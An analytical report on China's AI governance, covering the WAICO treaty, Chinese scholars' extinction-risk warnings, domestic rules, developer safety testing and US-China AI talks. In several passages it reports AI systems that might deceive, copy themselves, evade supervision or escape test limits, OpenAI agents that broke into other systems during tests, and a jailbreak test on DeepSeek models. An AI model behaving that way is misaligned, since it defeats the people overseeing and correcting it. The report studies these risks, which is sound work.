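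Little of China's own language about danger reached the treaty. On 17 July, the day after the signing, Xi warned of losing control of AI, and the chair's statement from the same conference included calls for global mechanisms to manage a crisis and firm limits on what AI agents may do. WAICO's functions cover none of this, though China had more freedom to design it than any other institution. When Guo welcomed China's ratification in November, he spoke of practical cooperation, capacity-building and sharing the benefits of AI, and Xinhua's report of his remarks doesn't mention risk.

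There are reasons for this other than insincerity. The United States has not signed, so WAICO would have had almost no frontier laboratories to inspect except Chinese ones, and Beijing was never likely to accept that. Intrusive powers would also have put off governments that joined to get training and technology. China may prefer to discuss loss of control directly with Washington, and the Council can still create a working group on accidents or evaluation. But nothing in the treaty supports the idea that China founded WAICO mainly to contain dangerous AI.

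### How WAICO fits with the UN

WAICO is independent of the UN, although its treaty follows the principles of the UN Charter. It does not report to the General Assembly, which has no say over its budget. Its functions overlap with the UN's work on capacity-building and with the Global Dialogue, where governments also discuss how to make their rules compatible.

On 31 July 2026, China's mission briefed representatives of more than 70 countries and organisations at UN headquarters. Ambassador Fu Cong said that WAICO would complement and reinforce the UN's work through capacity-building, policy dialogue, technical cooperation and AI applications, according to China Daily (2026). He again called the UN the main channel for governing AI. Asked about regulation, he warned that too much would stifle innovation, but that leaving companies unrestricted could expose societies to AI's dangers.

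Amandeep Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy on technology, was firmer about who should be in charge. He praised the Shanghai conference for making capacity-building an international priority and said that different initiatives should complement one another, but added, "I think the UN should remain the inclusive home for AI governance." Xinhua's *中方在联合国举行2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议吹风会* (2026) reports Gill's praise and his hope that WAICO will work closely with the UN, but omits that sentence. China Daily's reporter included it, but Xinhua's readers would have thought that the UN had fewer reservations.

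Guterres had been warmer in Shanghai two weeks earlier. He called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His presence at the signing gave the organization some of the UN's prestige. He also said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table." China can quote this as an endorsement because WAICO is open to all states, but every nation already has a seat at the UN, and fewer than one in five UN members has signed up to WAICO.

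Zambia and Pakistan, both founding members, welcomed the organisation at Fu's briefing. Moses Jeres, a counsellor at Zambia's mission, said that computing power remains the main constraint for most African countries. He called the commitments made in Shanghai on computing infrastructure and standards "of real consequence". Pakistan's ambassador, Asim Iftikhar Ahmad, called WAICO timely and argued that, in addition to finished AI products, developing countries need data, computing power, models and technical support so that they can build and adapt AI themselves.

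These friendly comments were made at a Chinese event and reported by a Chinese state newspaper, so the absence of criticism means little. The speakers' requests are more informative. Jeres asked for what China has been vaguest about, and Ahmad asked for something that a company selling finished products has little reason to provide. If WAICO offers mainly courses and product demonstrations, two of its keenest members will have reason to complain.

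### What is WAICO for?

Signatures show that governments are interested in what WAICO might offer, but they are poor evidence of what it will do. The organisation has not yet opened, so the competing views of its purpose rest mostly on the treaty, the membership and China's past behaviour.

The most favourable view is that WAICO serves countries that richer states have left out. Many states belonged to none of the main AI initiatives in 2024, and WAICO offers them membership with no entry conditions, a vote and probably low fees. SESEC calls it a developing-country counterpart to the Global Partnership on AI, which is linked to the OECD, a group of mostly rich market economies. This view explains why Lesotho or Togo might join, but it explains China's motives less well, because China could have helped those countries through the UN or continued to help them by itself.

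Others see WAICO as a rival to Western bodies, and perhaps to the UN. SESEC sees it as the result of years of Chinese effort to build an alternative governance system rather than accept existing rules. Magliveras argues that the UN has failed to regulate AI and that newcomers will naturally try to usurp its role. He also doubts that WAICO's promoters care much whether Western states join.

The evidence that WAICO is a rival to Western clubs is fairly strong, since it covers some of the same subjects and has almost none of the same members. The case that it is a rival to the UN is weaker. The treaty commits WAICO to convergence with the UN process, and China has gained too much from the UN to want to replace it, since it can count on more votes there than the United States on this subject. China is more likely to use WAICO to prepare positions that WAICO's members then support at the UN. WAICO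 could also outlast the UN's own forum, the Global Dialogue, and if the General Assembly decides not to renew that forum, WAICO's base in Shanghai would be an obvious place for many governments to continue talking.

A third view is that WAICO would serve China's commercial interests. The first function in Article 3 is matching supply with demand, and China is by far the largest AI supplier among the members. SESEC says this matching platform would advance China's "AI+" campaign. It also compares WAICO with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, and asks whether members will end up adopting Chinese-led standards.

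Standards can steer sales without forcing anyone to buy. Suppose WAICO agrees on a technical standard for AI in hospitals, and Chinese engineers wrote most of it because few other members had the staff. Chinese products would probably meet the standard from the start. A health ministry that then required it would find Chinese suppliers cheapest and quickest, and a European company would have to adapt its product or give up the contract. SESEC works for European standards bodies and so has an interest in raising this worry, but standards do have this effect, and European companies have benefited from it elsewhere.

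Some members want this standards work for themselves. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. It leaves out capacity-building, which Chinese officials usually put first. Russia and Brazil have their own AI companies and may resist standards that favour Chinese ones.

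The commercial view fits the treaty's text best, though it doesn't exclude the favourable one. The same platform could provide cheaper AI for Kenya's farmers and a new customer for a Chinese company. The members' bargaining position will depend partly on whether WAICO pays for the data, computing power and local models that Pakistan asked for, because a country that can adapt AI itself can change supplier more easily.

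## Chinese scholars: their views on extreme risk and their roles at the UN

WAICO's treaty gives the organisation no power to stop a dangerous AI project. Eight months before governments signed it, the Chinese scientist Zeng Yi and his colleagues had proposed giving such power to a body under the UN. Several of China's best-known AI scholars have warned that AI could wipe out humanity, a warning no Chinese official has given at the UN. Other scholars worry more about slow development, unclear laws or conflict with the United States.

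### Scholars who warn of extinction

Zeng leads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and was a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences when he briefed the Security Council in July 2023. He told the Council that AI systems process information without really understanding it, so people should not trust them to make decisions. He also argued that AI carries a near-term risk of human extinction because people have no good defence against AI that exploits human weaknesses. He saw a long-term risk of extinction as well, because nobody has given a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people, a reason to protect humans.

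The long-term argument is incomplete, because a system with no reason to protect people may also have no reason to harm them. The missing step is that the system pursues some other goal and people are in the way. Zeng also asked the Council to consider a working group on AI, peace and security. The Council has debated AI several times since, but there is no sign of such a group.

Later that year Zeng joined the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI. Its final report, which he helped write, did not recommend an international AI agency, though the members thought one might become necessary if the risks grew. Zeng's later proposals go well beyond the report.

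Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University and a Turing Award winner, published "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" in *Science* in May 2024 with 24 co-authors, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. They argued that developers do not know how to make a highly capable system reliably pursue the intended aims. A system with a slightly wrong goal might copy itself, gain influence or hide its intentions to reach that goal. If people could no longer stop it, humanity could go extinct.

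The co-authors wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to halt it if dangerous abilities appeared. In October 2025 Yao also signed a public call to prohibit superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe.

Xue Lan and Gao Qiqi, who also co-wrote the *Science* article, work on public policy. Xue is a Tsinghua professor who chairs an expert committee on AI governance for China's science ministry. Most of his own work is about how institutions can regulate technology that changes faster than they do. Gao, now at Fudan University in Shanghai, helped write the university's index of AI governance.

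The same few Chinese scholars sign most of the international statements on extreme risk. Their example shows that respected scholars in China can hold such views, but it is poor evidence of what Chinese AI researchers in general believe.

### Scholars who put development, law or security first

Zhang Linghan, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, was the other Chinese member of the Advisory Body. In a 2023 article she proposed regulating generative AI in layers, with rules that favour development for the basic model and more detailed duties for companies offering services to the public. This approach makes sense for fraud or false information, which mostly reach people through a service. It fits loss of control less well, because a dangerous ability can appear in the basic model before anyone builds a service on it.

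Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, is now at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. At an event in Paris in February 2025, she said that worsening relations between China and the United States were hurting cooperation on AI safety. She also defended open-source AI, arguing that outsiders can find its faults. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, has worked with American researchers on a shared glossary of AI terms. Governments would struggle to agree on limits to a weapon without a common definition of it.

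Li Yan directs the technology and cybersecurity institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security. In the first issue of a Fudan journal from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026), Li treats AI mainly as a force in great-power competition and war, but also calls for scientifically defined risk thresholds and "red lines", meaning things that no developer may do. Scholars concerned mainly with national security can therefore support some of the same policies as those concerned about human extinction.

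The two Chinese members of the UN's Scientific Panel are better known for building and applying AI than for studying extreme risk. Wang Jian founded Alibaba Cloud, and Song Haitao leads the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute. The Secretary-General chose the candidates after an open call, so their backgrounds are weak evidence that Beijing wanted to keep extreme risk off the Panel. The Panel has written about loss of control at length, but it does not attribute positions to individual members in its reports.

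### The 2025 study: a UN safety system

Zeng's most ambitious proposal is in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, which the World Internet Conference published in November 2025. He led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. Zhang Linghan contributed, as did Wendy Hall and Jimena Viveros, two more former members of the Advisory Body.

They want a UN platform with a mandate from the General Assembly. It would coordinate the UN agencies that work on AI, set standards and have some authority to supervise how states apply them. International conventions could gradually add binding duties. Officials and experts would discuss routine risks, and the most serious ones would go to ministers or heads of government. An appendix matches each proposed mechanism with existing treaties and organisations, and the table lists the main ones.

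| Mechanism | What it would do | Existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Track new AI abilities across borders and assess them regularly | UN climate panel; International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
| Common risk scale | Give countries one way to grade AI risks | IAEA's scale for nuclear accidents |
| Frontier model monitoring | Assess high-risk models and report dangers to other countries | IAEA inspections; treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents |
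| Control of key resources | Coordinate the management of computing power, chips, data and algorithms | World Trade Organization (WTO); aviation and shipping agencies |
| Emergency intervention | Suspend risky experiments, halt the deployment of models and freeze funding | World Health Organization (WHO) emergency committees |
| Compliance review | Check whether states keep their promises | IAEA inspections; WTO trade policy reviews |
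| Dispute settlement | Settle conflicts among governments, companies and researchers | WTO dispute settlement |
| Shared but unequal duties | Ask more of countries with more technology | UN climate convention |
| Long-term finance | Set up AI development funds | Global Environment Facility |

Emergency intervention goes furthest but has the weakest precedent. A WHO emergency committee advises the organisation's director-general, who can then recommend measures to governments but cannot close a laboratory or freeze a bank account. Zeng's group proposes a similar committee with far more power. The group does not say who would order a suspension, what evidence would be enough, or whether the country concerned could block it, and China and the United States would both want to know before signing anything.

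The IAEA and the WTO also have problems as models for AI governance. IAEA inspectors can measure uranium, but a developer can copy a trained AI model onto another computer and leave nothing physical for inspectors to measure. The WTO's appeals court has not worked since 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of judges. Zeng's group accept that AI governance cannot simply copy older systems, but they say little about the hard question of what to change.

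The group criticise export controls much as Chinese diplomats do. They also say unequal access to computing power holds back poorer countries, and suggest debt relief for countries that meet targets for building technical capacity. But a UN system to manage chips and computing power would limit China's freedom as well as America's.

### The 2026 study: present harms and weak preparation

A year later, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led a second study, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). It divides risks into five groups by the harm they do:

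- **Misuse and crime:** for example, criminals have used AI-generated voices to impersonate senior American officials.
- **Damage to information:** a fake video claimed that a candidate in Ireland's 2025 presidential election had withdrawn.
- **Failures in critical systems:** many banks could lose a service at once because they depend on the same few AI suppliers.
- **Effects on thinking and society:** in one experiment, school students practised mathematics with an AI tutor that gave direct answers. After losing access, they scored about 17% lower in exams than students who had never used it.
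- **Catastrophic and existential risks:** these include loss of control, deception, AI that copies itself and the spread of dangerous abilities.

The researchers rank the first three groups as the most pressing today. They judge urgency by how much harm is already happening, how fast it spreads and how little time remains to act. They judge consequences separately, by how far harm could reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it. Both judgements are qualitative and use no numerical thresholds.

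The researchers rank fraud first for urgency, but this does not mean they think it matters more than extinction. For harm that could be vast and irreversible, they want systems tested before release and a way to shut them down. They also write that humanity has no rigorous scientific guarantee of controlling superintelligence, and that developers should proceed cautiously until they can show adequate safety. This position is milder than the call for a ban that Yao signed, but more explicit than anything in the Chinese speeches at the UN.

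The evidence for urgency includes a count of AI incidents and hazards in the news. An OECD monitor recorded about 2,700 in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025 and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. The researchers acknowledge that changes in media coverage and collection methods affect the totals. The count also provides almost no evidence of how likely an unprecedented disaster is.

#### How the researchers graded 24 countries

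The second half of the study covers how well governments have prepared. For each country, the researchers searched public documents for 130 specific facts, such as whether a law requires companies to report AI incidents. They grouped these facts under 22 indicators in six areas: institutions, technical safety, verification, monitoring and response, accountability, and international cooperation.

The researchers graded each country from S (the best) to D on every indicator, according to which key conditions it met. For adversarial testing, in which experts try to make a system misbehave, an S requires published results for specific models, tests of whole systems or agents, and arrangements for assessment before release. A country with only official guidance gets a C. The researchers count S and A as "relatively stable arrangements". They did not add up the grades or rank the countries.

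| Indicator | Countries with stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Spotting and monitoring risks | About two-thirds |
| Responding to incidents and learning from them | About 40% |
| Adversarial testing and safety audits | Under 40% |
| Sharing warnings and holding exercises across borders | Under 30% |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
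| Controlling permissions and deployment | About a fifth |

A quarter of the 24 countries is only six. If an AI agent damaged a bank in one of the other 18, the bank might have no established way to warn regulators, and foreign banks using the same agent might learn of it too late. This supports the researchers' call for common incident reports and joint exercises.

The grades are rough, however. A "no" means the researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched, so a secretive government may be better prepared than its grade suggests. The results are also a weak guide to the Global South, because the sample has 13 high-income countries, eight upper-middle-income ones, including China, and just three poorer ones: Egypt, Ethiopia and India.

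The study also excludes military AI, although it calls the subject an important part of AI safety. The 2025 study discussed autonomous weapons and human control over nuclear weapons. Leaving these topics out probably made it easier for companies and foreign researchers to take part, but it means the study doesn't cover some of the ways AI could kill very large numbers of people.

Zeng's group made more modest recommendations in 2026. It proposed joint tests, emergency contacts and small pilot projects, and no longer called for an international power to suspend research. It also suggested exploring "hardware attestation", in which a chip provides proof of what is running on it. This could help one country check another's promises without sending inspectors into its laboratories. Chinese officials have offered nothing comparable at the UN.

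### Fudan University's Global South view

Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance opened at the World AI Conference in July 2025, and the UN's technology envoy visited it the next day, according to PECC, an Asia-Pacific economic forum. The Shanghai government supports the centre. In the first issue of its journal, Fudan's president wrote that the university had long valued "serving national strategies".

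The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Global AI Governance Index (2026)* (2026) compares 40 economies. Its final score is the plain average of four dimensions:

- **Capability:** computing power, algorithms and data
- **Responsibility:** openness to international cooperation, and trustworthiness
- **Inclusiveness:** use by disadvantaged groups, access to models, and aid to developing countries
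- **Sustainability:** environmental, economic and social conditions

The researchers rescale each of 37 indicators from 0 to 100, with the best economy at 100 and the worst at 0. They then average the scores in stages. The United States comes first with 77.5 points and China second with 71.4, well ahead of France on 57.6. China ranks first on inclusiveness.

The authors call this a Global South view mainly because of its inclusiveness. They argue that older indices favour rich countries by rewarding technical strength, while most of the world cares more about whether AI is affordable and shared. So the index gives credit for open-weight models, support for many languages, low running costs and finance for digital infrastructure in developing countries.

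This choice cuts the American lead from about 13 points to 6, because China scores 75.1 on inclusiveness and the United States 60.4. There is a fair case for including the dimension, since a cheap model in Swahili is worth more to a Kenyan clinic than a record in computing power. But many of its indicators measure what suppliers and donors provide, so a country that only receives aid is unlikely to score well on those. Few measure what people in poorer countries gain.

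The full Chinese text of the index describes the framework as closely matching China's own ideas about governing AI. It also acknowledges that some national figures are estimates and that the team filled gaps with values from similar economies. The aid scores need particular care because one uses OECD data on aid without conditions, and China does not report its aid to the OECD. The text also praises China for attaching no political conditions to its aid, but the OECD's usual measure is whether the recipient must buy from the donor's companies, which Chinese loans often require.

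The index is even less useful as a guide to extreme risk. Its closest indicator is the number of AI incidents, which comes from the OECD and makes up one twenty-fourth of the total. If that figure comes from the same media-based monitor that Zeng's group uses, a country with a censored press could look safer only because its journalists report fewer incidents. No indicator covers loss of control, even though Gao had signed the warning in *Science*.

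Another Fudan team, Yao Xu and colleagues (2026), discusses that danger at length in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, describing how AI might improve itself beyond human understanding or pretend to follow rules while evading supervision. They want red lines for failures of highly autonomous systems and for AI attacks on power grids and financial systems. Some of their evidence is weak. For example, they list chatbots' claims to be conscious as possible warning signs, but a model can produce such claims by imitating human writing.

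Their argument about developing countries is more persuasive. They write that cooperation between North and South should move from "technology transfer" to "capacity co-building", which means local computing power, models for neglected languages, long-term training and tools for safety evaluation. In their view, equipment sales, access to platforms and short courses are not enough. This criticism applies to much of what China has offered so far, including its two-week courses, though the team do not direct it at Beijing.

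The same team praise Malaysia for a "sovereign" AI system that runs on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's open models. A Malaysian company controls the system and its data, which gives the country some independence. But calling the system "sovereign" overstates that independence, because Malaysia would still need new chips from China.

*The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), also from Fudan, groups developing countries by their capabilities and places Pacific and Caribbean island states in one of the groups. This is a useful correction to speeches that treat the Global South as having one set of needs. A small island may want to share evaluators with its neighbours, while India can train its own.

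### How ideas reach officials

In February 2025 Chinese scholars presented the China AI Safety and Development Association in Paris during an international AI summit. Fu Ying, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan were among those involved. The association is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the industry ministry's China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. It gives foreign AI safety institutes a Chinese counterpart. Unlike a regulator, it cannot order a company to test a model or delay a release.

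Its Chinese name puts development before safety, and its English name reverses the order. Each order suits what its audience most wants to hear, though the founders may simply have thought the English sounded better that way.

Scholars and officials communicate through the association, ministry committees, official lectures and confidential reports. Outsiders can rarely see these exchanges, so published documents are the best evidence of influence.

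"Agile governance" means adjusting rules quickly as a technology changes, and working with companies, without waiting for one complete law. The World Economic Forum promoted the term in 2018, and Xue developed it for Chinese readers. In June 2019 the ministry committee he chaired made it one of eight principles for AI. The phrase then appeared in China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. A committee of scholars clearly put the idea into official use before China took it abroad, though Xue did not invent it and others may have carried it further. The idea was also easy to accept because it leaves regulators free to decide how strict to be.

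Zeng's proposal for an emergency mechanism may have influenced Chinese policy, but no published evidence shows that it did. In a November 2025 study, his group proposed joint international action in an AI crisis, and in July 2026 the chair's statement at the World AI Conference called for global crisis management. However, officials had already asked for emergency response in the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, four months before the study. The 2026 statement also left out the study's proposed power to suspend research.

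### Can these scholars disagree with the state?

A sceptic could say that none of this work is independent, because Chinese scholars cannot safely contradict the Communist Party. Their institutions need official approval, and many of their phrases match official ones. On AI risk, though, several have gone well beyond what officials say at the UN:

- Zeng warned the Security Council of human extinction, which China's ambassador did not.
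- Yao, Xue and Gao asked governments to prepare to halt the development of dangerous systems, with no exception for China.
- Zeng's group proposed UN management of chips and computing power, and an international power to suspend research.
- The same group took the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime as a model for police cooperation, although China has refused to join it.
- Yao Xu's team wrote that China, like the United States, tends to avoid early laws that might slow innovation.

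These examples show that Chinese scholars do more than repeat official positions, but not that they can criticise whatever they like. Both World Internet Conference studies discuss privacy, but neither examines surveillance by the Chinese state. The real cases of AI escaping test limits in the 2026 study involve OpenAI and Anthropic. Citing them is reasonable because both companies published accounts of what happened, but the researchers describe no comparable failure at a Chinese laboratory.

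Scholars thus appear to have ample freedom to discuss what AI might do, but much less to discuss how the Chinese government uses it. The government may tolerate the warnings partly because they make China look responsible abroad and impose no burden until somebody acts on them. That would explain why officials allow Zeng to speak, but it is no reason to doubt his sincerity.

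## Whether China's rules at home and talks with Washington match its words

China's binding AI rules mostly govern what chatbots may tell the Chinese public. Its official guidance also discusses AI that threatens human survival, but no company has to follow it. In talks with the United States, China has agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, though the two governments have not said which incidents count.

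### Guidance on losing control of AI

The guidance comes from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) was meant to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, which makes it the most direct link between what China says abroad and what it tells its own developers. The first version already listed the risk that a future AI might copy itself, seek resources and power, and try to take control from people. SESEC called the framework a practical "toolbox" and expected new Chinese standards, and perhaps laws, to build on it.

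TC260 published version 2.0 of its framework in September 2025, two months after China's Action Plan left out systems acting beyond human direction. China Daily (2025) reported that the main change was a new principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called this a "major leap" and said the framework is meant to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. The Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, published Wang's commentary on its website, so it was evidently comfortable with that reading.

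Version 2.0 also warns that without good controls, extremists could use AI models to learn how to design or make nuclear, biological, chemical or missile weapons. Models learn from a huge range of texts, some of them about these weapons, and can look up more while answering a question. Chinese diplomats have warned the Security Council about terrorists for years but have never explained how AI would help terrorists.

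The framework sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise when people apply it, and wider ones derived from its use, such as harm to employment. Xi Jinping's phrase "inherent and derived risks" probably came from technical specialists, since it appeared in their guidance ten months before he used it in Shanghai.

Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, treat version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework as a roadmap for future standards and a guide to how China's technical experts and policy advisers see AI risk. They found growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, alongside the Communist Party's long-standing concern with what people can read and say. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the new version also gives detailed technical recommendations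 for each stage of an AI system's life, from development to use.

A developer that ignores the framework breaks no law. The framework is also partly aimed at foreigners. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the government released it in Chinese and English and said it would help cooperation under multilateral mechanisms. But its detailed recommendations for China's own engineers suggest that the government wanted to do more than look responsible abroad.

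Chinese guidance can also gain force over time. In February 2024 TC260 issued a technical document on the security of generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content. It became a national standard the following year, and companies that want to register a chatbot now test the chatbot against it. Version 2.0's advice on loss of control could also become a standard, but so far it has not.

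### What the binding rules cover

The main binding rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. Companies must keep illegal content out of their services and uphold "core socialist values", which in practice means censoring criticism of the Party. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also assess the service's security and file details of its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration.

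To register, a company typically writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, and the model has to give acceptable answers at least 90% of the time. The risks include political content, discrimination, theft of trade secrets and invasion of privacy, but not loss of control or help with making weapons. The 2024 document told companies to be careful with AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to watch for help with malware and with biological or chemical weapons, but the standard sets no test for any of these dangers.

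Officials apply the registration rules. Shanghai announced three newly registered services in June 2026 and Beijing announced two in July, according to headlines from Yicai. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content with both a visible mark and hidden data in the file. Both duties cost companies money, so they are better evidence of the government's priorities than its speeches, and they mainly show that it cares a great deal about controlling information.

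The Interim Measures have two relevant gaps. They apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so they don't protect a Kenyan clinic using a Chinese model. They also exempt companies that develop AI without offering it to the public there. The OpenAI agents that broke into other systems in 2026 did so during training and tests. If the same thing happened inside a Chinese laboratory, the Interim Measures would not apply, though other laws, such as those against hacking, might.

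China has done less about frontier models themselves. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, directs the state to strengthen AI risk monitoring and assessment but sets no test that frontier developers must pass. In July 2026 Xi was still calling for new laws and early-warning systems, and Xiaomeng Lu wrote in DigiChina's forum that China "imposes modest requirements on foundation models". The Cyberspace Administration had just issued an initiative on AI agents, but it dealt with global governance, with a section on "respecting diverse governance models", and placed few demands on Chinese developers in particular.

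### What Chinese developers test and publish

Chinese companies have made some safety promises of their own. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed international commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, under which developers were to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic commitments on testing and transparency.

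Chinese AI companies have published much less than they promised to do. METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frontier safety policies in December 2025, and none was Chinese. In such a policy, a developer sets out which abilities it considers dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. A company without one might still run good tests, but outsiders have no way to know.

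The Future of Life Institute, the American campaign group behind the call to prohibit superintelligence that Andrew Yao signed, graded eight companies that same month. The grades rest on public documents and the companies' own answers to a survey:

| Company | Country | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States and United Kingdom | C |
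| xAI | United States | D |
| Z.ai | China | D |
| Meta | United States | D |
| DeepSeek | China | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− |

The Chinese companies scored about as badly as xAI and Meta, so the gap was between three Western developers and the other five companies. None of the eight scored above a D on preparing for existential risk. The index rewards disclosure, so it may underrate a company that tests carefully but doesn't publish its results.

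Tests of the models partly avoid that problem. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The centre is part of the government of China's main rival, so it had good reason to publicise a bad result. But DeepSeek's models are free to download, so anyone who doubted the figure could repeat the test, and a gap this large is unlikely to come from bias alone.

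The best Chinese work on dangerous capabilities has come from a state-backed laboratory. In July 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety group, published a framework of red lines for AI models. The laboratory then tested Chinese and foreign models for cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, deception, self-copying and other abilities. No model crossed a red line, though several came close enough to need stronger safeguards. Chinese researchers can run these tests, so a lack of expertise in China does not explain the companies' silence.

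All this evidence dates from 2025, and developers have since replaced the models involved, so Chinese companies may have improved. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax all had contributors to the 2026 World Internet Conference study, which calls for testing before release and capability thresholds set in advance. The study does not bind those companies, but they almost certainly know about its recommendations.

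### Open-weight models and possible limits on access

China presents its open-weight models as a gift to developing countries, and many users there benefit. Users can keep the models they download, which protects them from losing access but also means that nobody can recall a dangerous model. A company can shut down a model on its own servers or return to an earlier version, as the World Internet Conference study recommends for the riskiest systems. If Moonshot AI found a dangerous flaw in Kimi K3, it could post a corrected version, but it could not make anyone delete the old one.

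The safest time to act is therefore before release, the stage about which Chinese developers publish least. Others are also unprepared. According to the study, fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it covered had stable arrangements for data governance, supply chains and open-source AI, which together formed one indicator.

In 2026 the media began to report that Beijing might restrict access to some Chinese open models. Rebecca Arcesati, writing in DigiChina's forum, thought the reports left the motive unclear: officials might be worried about dangerous models, or they might want to stop technology and know-how from leaking abroad. Kendra Schaefer added that companies have a commercial reason to close their models even if the government does nothing, because training a frontier model is expensive and a company can earn more by selling access than by giving the model away.

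The details of any restriction would help to show which explanation is right. If Beijing cares about misuse, it should test models for dangerous abilities and withhold those that fail from both Chinese and foreign users, since criminals in China can misuse a model as easily as criminals abroad. If it is worried about losing know-how, it would more likely let Chinese companies keep using the models and block foreigners. A rule based on a model's quality, with no safety test, would also suggest that Beijing wants to protect its technology. Officials could have both motives, and a rule could serve both.

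Either kind of limit would hurt China's reputation among developing countries. Its diplomats have spent three years condemning technological barriers, and a ban on foreign downloads would be such a barrier. Xi may have had these reports in mind when he backed open-source AI in Shanghai. But even if Beijing imposed a limit for real safety reasons, a university in Zambia that had built its services on Chinese models would see it as a broken promise unless Beijing published the tests behind it.

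### The official talks with Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first government meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. Two years later, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a new government dialogue on AI during Trump's visit to Beijing. China's foreign ministry said the two powers should work together to promote AI's development and improve its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry named no specific danger. American and other specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the new channels would achieve.

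The talks began in New York in September, during a round of trade negotiations. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the American one, according to the state broadcaster CCTV. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry as calling this the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism. It was also the first under Trump, as Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) had predicted. The Global Times headline omits these qualifications, but the two countries had already held AI talks in Geneva.

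At the meeting, Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent kept chip export controls out of it and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted.

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments agreed to create a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, meet again in November and open a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). China accepted this safety measure without any known concession on chips in return. This is a small point in its favour, because its UN speeches nearly always pair warnings about AI with complaints about technology barriers. Fu Cong attacked exclusive "small circles" at the Security Council on the day Xi's visit began.

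The White House called the deal the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the American title is not proof that the two sides are discussing machines far more capable than people. The White House said that China had agreed to use the term, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, but the State Council's text doesn't use it.

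In October Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that China and the United States had both the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. He wanted them to "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). This is in tension with China's message to developing countries that rules for everyone should come from the UN, where they have a vote. Talks between the two countries make practical sense because they build nearly all the leading models. But if Washington and Beijing settled the rules first, the rest of the world would be in much the same position that Chinese diplomats have complained about since 2023.

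In a November speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, Bessent said that the United States had begun work on a new round of talks and that the channel would let either side promptly warn the other of a serious AI incident, according to Sputnik. He also expected the American side to bring up pre-release checks on advanced systems and human authority over important decisions. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that China's public summary listed neither topic. By 17 November the governments had not announced a date for the next meeting.

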